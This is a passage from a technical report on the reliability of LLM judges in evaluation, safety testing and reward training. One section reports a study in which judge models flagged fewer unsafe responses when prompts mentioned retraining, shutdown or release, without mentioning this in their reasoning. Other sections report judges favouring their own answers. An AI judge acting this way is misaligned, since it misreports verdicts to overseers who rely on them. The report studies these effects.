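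The result also depends on how common conflict items are. A is the better system when they make up more than about 5% of the benchmark. With its random-swap rates, GPT-4o puts A ahead only when their share exceeds 22%, so it picks the wrong winner between about 5% and 22%. With the plausible-swap rates, it picks the wrong winner only between about 5% and 7%. Random swaps include many absurd references, so the first row is closer to a worst case than to a forecast for ordinary benchmarks.

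When J is negative, the judge ranks A and B in the wrong order on the conflict items themselves. Qwen-2.5-72B's random-swap rates on SciQ (t = 47.1%, f = 76.9%) give a J of −0.298, which turns A's real lead of 35 points on conflict items into a judged lead of 10.4 points for B. Applying the same judge's SciQ rates to the other items as well gives B a judged lead of 3.4 points overall.

These figures assume that every answer to a conflict item matches either the evidence or what the judge believes. Lee and colleagues measured false acceptance only on answers that match the judge's belief, which a judge has a special reason to pass. Real systems also give answers that match neither. Suppose half of each system's wrong answers to conflict items match neither, and Qwen-2.5-72B passes 14.5% of these, the same rate at which it passed wrong answers when the reference was true. Its average false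 acceptance rate then falls to 45.7%, and A leads on conflict items by half a point instead of trailing by ten. An evaluator should therefore measure false acceptance on the mistakes that the systems under test make.

### Correcting the scores

If the evaluator knows the judge's acceptance rates, the equation for the judged pass rate can be solved for the real one:

estimated true rate = (judged rate − f) / (t − f)

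*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction the same way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the worked case, GPT-4o passed 25.9% of A's answers to conflict items. Subtracting 8.3 and dividing by 18.5 gives 95%, the correct figure.

The evaluator has to correct the scores separately for each kind of item. If the evaluator applies one pair of rates to both systems' overall scores, f cancels out and the judged difference is just divided by J, so B's false lead of 0.2 points would grow slightly instead of disappearing.

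*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that its correction for judge errors still works when the proportion of correct answers differs between the human-labelled set and the test set, provided that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Conflict items violate that condition, so error rates measured on ordinary items can't correct scores on them.

Evaluators sometimes borrow rates in this way because they lack the right labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 labelled similar pairs and 91 of 94 labelled dissimilar pairs, and the researchers used these rates to correct estimates based on 65,704 pairs. But the labelled set contained no pairs of two human reviewers' comments. The researchers acknowledge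 that applying the same rates to such pairs is plausible but untested.

### The loss of precision

Dividing by J also magnifies random error. Suppose the benchmark in the worked case has 1,000 questions, of which 200 are conflict items. If people graded A's answers to those 200 perfectly, the margin of error on A's 95% score would be about 3 points either way. The corrected estimate would have a margin of 3.6 points with GPT-5's random-swap rates and 33 points with GPT-4o's.

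Those margins assume that the evaluator knows the judge's rates exactly. In practice, the rates come from a limited number of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a variance formula that includes this extra uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here p is the judged pass rate on n test answers, θ is the estimated true rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and right answers. If people label 100 of each, the margin for GPT-4o on A's conflict items grows to about 55 points. The evaluator would learn almost nothing from those 200 labels, whereas people could have graded all of A's answers to those items with the same number.

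The formula also shows which labels are most useful. When a system is nearly always right, θ² is close to 1 and (1 − θ)² is close to 0, so almost all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its true acceptance rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends starting with a small pilot, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between right and wrong answers.

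### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. People label a random sample of a system's answers, and the judge grades all of them. The estimate is

human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

If the judge passes a higher share of answers overall than in the sample, the sample was probably a little harder than average, so the estimate moves up. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. The PPI++ version sets λ to minimise the variance of the estimate.

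Suppose people label 50 of A's 200 answers to conflict items and find 47 (94%) right. GPT-4o passed 12 of those 50 (24%) and 52 of all 200 (26%). With GPT-4o's random-swap rates, the best weight for the judge's scores is about 0.05, so the estimate rises only to 94.1%. With GPT-5's rates, the weight would be about 0.79. A poor judge therefore does little harm under this method, because the estimate relies mostly on the human labels.

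The drawback is that each system needs its own labels. James Fiedler explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reusing one system's labels for another avoids bias only if λ equals 1/J. That reduces the method to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is unstable when J is small.

Conflict items may need only a modest number of human labels. If people graded 50 answers from each system in the worked case, A's lead on those items would be about 35 points, with a margin of error of 15. GPT-4o could grade the other 800 questions, with a correction based on its rates on those questions. A's overall lead would then be 5.4 points, with a margin of error of about 4, treating the judge's rates on ordinary items as known and the two systems' results as independent. The 100 human labels would therefore be enough to show that A is ahead.

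### When the error rates differ between systems

The difference formula assumes that the judge treats both systems' answers to the same kind of item alike. Fiedler shows what can happen when it doesn't, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

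| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with rates shared by both systems | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each system | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each system | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the right model first but exaggerated its lead, and the interval missed the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval but didn't fix these errors.

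Fiedler recommends checking J for each system before correcting any scores, and not sharing rates between systems if J clearly differs. Sharing can be unsafe even when the difference in J looks small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet the raw scores put Qwen ahead by 4.6 points, and the shared correction increased that lead to 8.9.

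### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has ranked language models since 2023 by how often their summaries depart from the source article. A small classifier called HHEM grades the summaries, and by 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes this leaderboard and introduces a second one, FaithJudge, which uses an LLM judge. Before grading a summary, the judge receives other models' summaries of the same article in which human annotators have marked the errors.

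The examples help considerably. On the clear-cut cases in FaithBench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge averaged 84% accuracy across faithful and unfaithful summaries, compared with 68.8% for the best ordinary detector. FaithJudge's ranking of ten models disagreed with the human ranking on 6 pairs of models, while the original leaderboard disagreed on 16. A random ranking would get about half of the 45 possible pairs wrong, so the original leaderboard was better than chance on these models, but not by a wide margin.

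The comparison is somewhat biased against HHEM, because HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which articles went into FaithBench. HHEM can also grade a summary of any text, while FaithJudge can grade new summaries only of articles that people have already annotated.

FaithJudge's errors depend on the kind of item, and in a way that matters when faithfulness and truth diverge. The table gives the share of summaries it passed, by the label that human annotators had given them:

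| Human label | Summaries | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 87% |
| Benign (unsupported but acceptable from general knowledge) | 84 | 60% |
| Questionable | 67 | 43% |
| Unwanted | 396 | 19% |

If the standard is strict faithfulness, both benign and unwanted additions should fail, but the judge passes benign ones three times as often as unwanted ones. Suppose two systems each depart from the source in 20% of their summaries, one only with benign additions and the other only with unwanted ones. The first would score about 8 points higher, although both are equally unfaithful. If the standard allows benign additions, the judge is too harsh on the first system, because it fails 40% of the summaries that contain them. Tamber and colleagues note that the human annotators often disagreed about benign and questionable cases, so some of the judge's errors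 may reflect doubtful labels.

The leaders can also change with the judge. Three models graded one another's 511 responses under the FaithJudge method, with these numbers of responses flagged:

| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

Two of the three judges, including o3-mini, rank Gemini first, while Gemini ranks o3-mini first, so a simple preference for one's own answers can't explain the change. Gemini's verdict rests on only two responses and is better described as a tie. Gemini's lead is 2.3 percentage points under one judge and 4.5 under another, so the size of the gap is less certain than the order suggests. All three judges rank Llama 4 Maverick last.

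### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires systems to answer only from the supplied document, even if outside knowledge contradicts it. The first version averaged the verdicts of three judge models to limit the influence of any one of them, and failed an answer for not addressing the request only if all three agreed. On average, the judges scored their own answers 3.23% higher than other models' answers.

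Unusually for a leaderboard, its creators published the judges' error rates on about 400 answers that people had labelled:

| Judge | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.8% | 56.5% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% | 45.2% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 32.3% | 0.51 |

On average, the judges passed 45% of the unfaithful answers, and J was 0.44. If these rates held for every system, the leaderboard would have shown less than half of each real difference between systems. With answers that didn't address the request still included, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 85.8% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 62.1%. Correcting for the judges' errors would change these scores to about 93% and 40%. The order would stay the same, but most of o1-preview's answers would now count as unfaithful to the document.

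The corrected figures are rough. Only about 60 of the labelled answers were unfaithful, so each false acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. The creators also chose the judges' prompts based on how well they performed on these same answers, which probably makes the rates look better than they would on new answers. The published rates don't separate true unfaithful answers from false ones, so they can't show whether the judges excused correct facts that came from memory, as FaithJudge often did.

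Averaging the judges' scores made the ranking less dependent on chance and on each judge's preferences. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the only judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on the public half of the benchmark but fourth on the private half. It was also fourth in the combined ranking. But averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, such as accepting too many unfaithful answers.

The second version, which Cheng and colleagues presented in December 2025, keeps the same questions but replaces the three judges with two newer ones. Its scores have 95% intervals of about ±2 points. Sampling 1,719 questions alone would produce an interval that wide for a score near 70%, so the published intervals appear to leave out uncertainty about the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) are within one point of each other, so even a small difference in how the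 judges treat each model's answers could change the order.

A single judge may be enough where the task is simple and the references are reliable. For FACTS Parametric, which has short answers with checked references, Cheng and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge with a panel that added o3 and Grok 4. Both gave the same ranking, so they kept the single judge.

### A comparison that depended on the judge

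Judging long answers against incomplete documents leaves more room for disagreement. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot in November 2026 with 30 cases, each with a three-part question and reference material that covered some or all of the parts. A system should answer the covered parts from the material and make no claims about the rest, so a true claim from memory still counts as an error.

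Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered every case five times. When Haiku judged the answers, it marked 54% of the parts in its own answers as correct and 44% of those in Llama's, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19). Claude Sonnet 5.5 then graded the same answers and marked 30% of the parts in Haiku's as correct and 32% of those in Llama's, a difference of −2 points (interval −11 to +8). Sonnet's grades therefore do not show which system was better.

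The judges disagreed mainly about additions. Haiku flagged an unsupported claim in 25% of its own answers to covered parts and 26% of Llama's, while Sonnet flagged 56% and 41%. Haiku was therefore more lenient than Sonnet towards both systems, especially itself. That could be self-preference, or Haiku's additions may be subtle enough for a weaker judge to miss. The pilot can't separate the two explanations.

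People also found these additions hard to judge. In the last of three rounds of blind labelling, Mohammadi agreed with Haiku on 20 of 30 parts and with Sonnet on 22. Many disagreements were over answers that made a slightly stronger claim than the material did, such as a plain "no" where the material said "many job sites prohibit bots". On rereading, Mohammadi judged that some of the disputed labels had been wrong.

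The pilot is too small to show how often a difference disappears when the judge changes, and the first interval barely excluded zero. A larger difference remained under both judges when the systems had to answer only from the material, with Haiku ahead by 12 points under one judge and 9 under the other. Both judges came from Anthropic, so the pilot doesn't show how a judge from another developer would have scored the systems.

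### What a leaderboard should publish

Fiedler proposes a reporting checklist for evaluations with LLM judges, and Mohammadi recommends reporting agreement for each type of verdict and results under more than one judge. For benchmarks on which the evidence, the judge's beliefs and the truth can disagree, a leaderboard should publish the following:

1. **The standard.** This includes the date of the evidence, which source takes precedence in a conflict, and whether true additions pass.
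2. **The judge's exact version and full prompt.** In the first FACTS Grounding tests, GPT-4o passed 32% of unfaithful answers with one prompt and 98% with another, so the model's name alone says little about how strict the judge is.
3. **True and false acceptance rates for each kind of item.** Conflict items and true additions need their own rows, with the number of human labels behind each rate. The wrong answers in the labelled set should come from the systems being ranked.
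4. **The same rates for each system, where labels allow.** Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a shared correction is justified. New systems need a fresh sample, because their answers may contain different mistakes.
5. **The share of conflict items and each system's score on them.** The share depends on the judge, since another model may believe different things, so it has to be measured again when the judge changes.
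6. **Raw and corrected scores side by side.** The leaderboard should name the correction and state whether its intervals cover the choice of questions, the limited number of human labels and variation between repeated verdicts.
7. **Scores under a second judge from another developer.** If two systems change places, the leaderboard should report their order as unsettled.
8. **The answers, verdicts and human labels for the public questions.** With these, other researchers can regrade the systems when someone finds a wrong reference or a better judge.

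If J is low or differs sharply between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the correction that gives the most attractive result. On a leaderboard, that could mean grouping systems into broad bands, or leaving a category unranked until people have graded enough of its answers.

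## Consequences for safety evaluation, quality control and training

Developers use judge verdicts to decide whether a system is safe to release, to check its work once it is in use, and to train the next version. Errors on conflict items can therefore do more damage in these uses than on a leaderboard. Few studies have measured that damage directly, and most of the evidence for it comes from question-answering tests.

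### A separate verdict on harm

An answer can be faithful to its source and still injure someone who acts on it. For example, an assistant that repeats a passage's advice to put motor oil on a tooth is faithful but unsafe. If a score averages faithfulness and safety, each marked 0 or 1, this assistant gets 0.5. An assistant that ignores the passage and gives harmless advice of its own also gets 0.5. Evaluators therefore can't tell from the average whether they need better documents or an assistant that uses the documents it is given.

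A verdict on truth can't replace a verdict on harm, since accurate instructions for making a poison are still dangerous. The harm verdict needs its own written policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-step policy. The judge identifies a category, such as "violence and hate", and a severity level, and the policy states which combinations are unsafe. A neutral remark that women have historically faced discrimination falls into that category but counts as safe because its severity is low.

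### Scoring a test with false documents

To test how an assistant handles bad evidence, evaluators plant a false document among those it retrieves. Suppose they ask 100 questions about drug doses and alter every leaflet to give a dangerously high dose. This invented table shows how two assistants respond:

| What the answer does | Assistant A | Assistant B | Agrees with the leaflet | True | Harmless |
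|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the leaflet's false dose | 60 | 15 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Gives the true dose from memory | 15 | 60 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Reports the leaflet's dose, warns that it is wrong and gives the true one | 10 | 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Declines to answer | 10 | 10 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gives another dose that is too high | 5 | 5 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A scores 70% for agreement with the leaflet and 25% for truth, while B scores 25% for agreement and 70% for truth. A's answers are harmless 35% of the time, compared with 80% for B's.

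Now suppose the judge mixes the two standards. If it grades half the answers of each kind by the leaflet and half by the truth, A and B both score 47.5%. If it passes only answers that satisfy both standards, as GPT-4o tended to do in Lee and colleagues' swapped-reference test, A and B both score 10%. If it passes answers that satisfy either standard, as Qwen-3-4B-think came close to doing, they both score 85%. In all three cases A and B get the same score, even though A repeats dangerous doses four times as often as B.

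The evaluator should therefore publish the count for each behaviour and apply the standards afterwards. The assistant's instructions also matter, because an assistant told to answer only from the supplied passages is following its instructions when it repeats a false one. Selvam and Ghosh gave their three systems that instruction, and 437 of 897 answers gave the altered claim, while only 22 gave the original one from memory. An evaluator who wants to measure resistance to false documents has to leave the assistant free to question them.

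### Judges that apply someone else's safety policy

Safety rules differ between countries and products, so evaluators often put their own policy in the judge's prompt. Alloula and colleagues tested whether 13 judges, three of them built for safety work, would apply policies that conflicted with their default judgments. One policy classified any mention of sexual content as unsafe and any mention of self-harm as safe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive category as unsafe, including a question about where to find help with self-harm.

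On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, so they made at most about a third of the necessary changes. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because the judges' average accuracy with the standard policy in the prompt was within 0.02 of their accuracy with no policy.

Two further experiments suggest that the problem comes from the judges' safety training rather than a general inability to follow rules. When a policy declared only ball sports unsafe, most judges applied it perfectly, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the items that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. When the prompt asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe" but kept the same definitions, the judges changed more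 than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a real policy. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by its rules and gave models varying amounts of the policy text. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others.

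The two studies are compatible. Bluesky's detailed rules mostly narrow familiar categories, such as threats and pornography, and Majumdar and colleagues never reversed a rule. A model can score well on such a policy by relying partly on its own idea of what is unsafe.

Specialised safety models may be less adaptable. Llama Guard scored 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and supplying the full policy didn't close the gap. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a safety model for user-defined policies, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard keeps its fixed categories even when the prompt includes a policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a "Controversial" label for cases on which reasonable policies differ. An evaluator with a strict policy can count those cases as unsafe, but the label doesn't help with a rule that the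 model's categories don't cover.

Newer safety models accept policies as free text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that can name the categories a text violates, and AdaGuard (2026) gives a separate verdict on each policy in a list. Before relying on such a judge, an evaluator should reverse one rule and count how many of the affected verdicts change. The evaluator could also ask the judge only for the category and severity and have a program apply the policy. Alloula and colleagues did not test this, but it would remove the step at which their judges seem to have failed.

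### Judges told what their verdicts will lead to

A safety verdict can also shift when the prompt mentions its consequences. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three judges mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four prompts. The responses ranged from plainly safe to overtly harmful. One prompt was neutral, and the others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

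The largest drop in flagging rate on the two safety benchmarks was for borderline responses. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of them under the neutral prompt but only 23.3% when the prompt mentioned release to millions, which ought to make a judge stricter. A keyword search of its written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a reviewer reading it would probably have missed the cause.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that such prompts make judges consistently lenient, but the published results differ between benchmarks. On HarmBench, the share of responses flagged fell in 30 of 36 comparisons and rose in three. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. The experiment is good evidence that a sentence unrelated to the response can change verdicts, but weaker evidence that it makes judges more lenient.

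It also doesn't test a conflict between evidence and truth. The judges received no reference answer, source passage or safety policy, so each applied its own standard of safety. Mentioning consequences might increase a judge's reliance on supplied evidence, reduce it or leave it unchanged. Evaluators can avoid the risk by leaving consequences out of the prompt. This also protects comparisons between systems, because a shift that mainly affects borderline answers favours systems that produce many of them.

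### Judge verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. An LLM judge can be the grader. Suppose a document contradicts what the system remembers and the reference answer comes from the document. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, following the document instead of memory earns Youden's J more on average (the judge's true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate). With the random-swap rates from Lee and colleagues, the advantage would be:

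| Judge and dataset | Passes answers from the document | Passes answers from memory | Advantage of following the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, NQ-Open | 98.7% | 7.4% | +0.91 |
| GPT-4o, NQ-Open | 26.8% | 8.3% | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 14.0% | 14.5% | −0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, SciQ | 47.1% | 76.9% | −0.30 |

Training with Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge would teach a system to ignore such documents, and training with GPT-4o would teach it almost nothing about them on science questions. GPT-5 carries the opposite risk, because if false documents and references copied from them get into the training set, the system would be rewarded for repeating their errors. These effects are inferred from question-answering tests, since Lee and colleagues measured verdicts and not the results of training. Random swaps also exaggerate the conflict, and with plausible swaps GPT-4o's advantage on NQ-Open would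 be +0.68.

*Judge as A Judge* (2025) trains a retrieval system on its own answers, some written with the retrieved documents and some without. A judge picks the better and worse answers. If the judge ignored the retrieved documents and relied on its own beliefs, it could repeatedly choose the answers written without the documents.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the best direct evidence of how a judge's errors spread. In 814 training runs, Yue and Vance taught two small models to either answer factual questions without documents or say "I don't know". The grader gave 1 for an answer it judged right, 0 for one it judged wrong and 0.5 for "I don't know". The judge reported the probability that an answer was correct. To teach the models to abstain, Yue and Vance made the judge strict by accepting only the 35% of answers it rated highest.

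One judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a probability of 0.96 and the threshold was above 0.98. In all, it rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states in the training set. After training, Llama-3.1-8B was tested on questions it hadn't seen in training. It refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, but still named those of present-day countries. It could still name most of the former capitals too, since it got 94% of the refused ones right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

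To establish the cause, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only the twelve verdicts by hand. Llama refused 31% of the questions about former capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, and 97% when all twelve were. Overall accuracy and the abstention rate didn't reveal the loss. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent it either, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

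Errors about single answers spread much less. On training questions, judges rewarded their own students' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. Nobody has run this experiment with documents. If the same holds there, a judge that accepts one false leaflet may do little damage beyond that leaflet. A judge that distrusts a recognisable kind of document, such as a recent amendment, could teach a system to distrust all documents of that kind. Copying whatever a document contains is also a general habit, so a judge that defers to documents could spread it widely.

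Judges don't always corrupt training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to provide the reward in training models to recall facts, and the judge's agreement with people rose from 89% to 95%. The same model performed badly on swapped science references, so its success on ordinary factual questions is weak evidence of how it would handle conflict items.

A developer can also remove the judge. Yue and Vance rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and it scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of the result from using an answer key. If a model already ignores the documents it is given, this method could reinforce that habit. *ReCon* (2026) trains models on conflicting documents with a fixed check against a target answer. This keeps a judge's beliefs out of the reward, but the developer still has to decide whether the target should match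 the document or the truth.

Fixed checks can also reward wrong answers. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes the usual reward for retrieval systems as a weighted sum of citation and correctness scores. Under this reward, an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, even if it also names a wrong dose. If the weights are equal, a wrong answer with perfect citations earns as much as a correct answer with no citations.

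*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) addresses excessive deference to misleading cues in the prompt rather than to documents. Its reward adds a bonus for resisting a false cue and a penalty for following one. It adds no bonus for agreeing with a true cue, because that could teach the model to always follow cues. The model's best strategy is then to ignore the cue. That is appropriate for a biased hint, but a system trained this way on documents might stop using good ones.

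### Reward models for grounded answers

General reward models learn from people's preferences for helpful, fluent answers, which need not depend on any document. Coman and colleagues built the RAGferee training pairs so that the preferred answer does depend on supplied passages. When the passages contain the answer, the rejected response either fails to address the question or departs from the passages, perhaps because the model that wrote it relied on memory. The largest RAGferee model reached 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7% for the best earlier reward model scored the same way. Training on 1,000 pairs was enough to beat all the earlier models.

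Those pairs may themselves be biased. DeepSeek-V3 alone labelled all the answers, and Coman and colleagues did not compare its labels with human labels. If DeepSeek-V3 sometimes accepted a true claim that was missing from the passages, the reward models would have learned to do the same.

A high score on *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) is weak evidence that a reward model checks answers against passages. The paper tested 45 reward models on retrieval tasks, and the best scored 78.3%. When Coman and colleagues removed the passages from the benchmark, four ordinary reward models lost only 3 to 5 points, and the RAGferee models improved.

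Franzone and colleagues built 1,220 pairs from questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They labeled faithfulness to the supplied passages separately from legal correctness and ranked faithfulness higher. When the passages contain the answer, a fully supported but legally wrong answer ranks above a legally correct one with an unsupported detail. That order is reasonable if the passages state current law, but if they are outdated, it would teach a model to prefer outdated answers.

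The best training mix tested raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on these pairs from 59.3% to 84.9%. Most of the gain depended on rewriting refusals and bad answers to match the length of good ones, and a similar mix without the rewriting reached only 66.0%. The model also improved on American housing statutes, from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had answered "yes" to nearly every housing question.

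Neither study used its reward models to train a question-answering system. Better ranking of answers should help, but whether it produces more faithful medical or legal answers is still untested.

### Quality control in medicine and law

Hospitals and law firms may keep using a judge after the guidance it checks against has changed. Alloula and colleagues tested judges on newer information with 194 prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, though it slightly lowered Qwen3's. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual set, most of which the judges probably already knew, did not consistently help. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rarer words.

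These results suggest that judges take in new information most readily when they have no earlier belief about it. A judge has no earlier belief about a newly approved drug, but a lower maximum dose for an old drug contradicts what it learned in training. Quality control is therefore most likely to fail when familiar rules are revised, though this is an inference from prompts about safety, not medicine or law.

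Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 answers, all correct, and 50 of them concern doses that changed after the judge's training. If the judge erred at GPT-4o's plausible-swap rates on NQ-Open, it would wrongly fail about 14 of those 50 answers and about 50 of the other 950. The overall failure rate would be about 6%, compared with about 5% if no doses had changed, and staff could easily overlook the difference. But nearly three in ten correct answers about changed doses would fail, and someone who trusted those verdicts might restore the old dose.

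A judge will also pass outdated answers if it accepts whatever matches its memory, and it may do so if it relies on an incomplete amendment record, as judges did with replaced internet standards. In law, this could mean approving advice based on a repealed provision.

The rates in the hospital example come from general-knowledge questions, and the only medical case among these judge tests, the toothache item, is a single verdict. A hospital or law firm should therefore measure its own judge's errors on guidance that has changed since the judge was trained. Until then, people should review answers that depend on that guidance against the dated text of the new rule.
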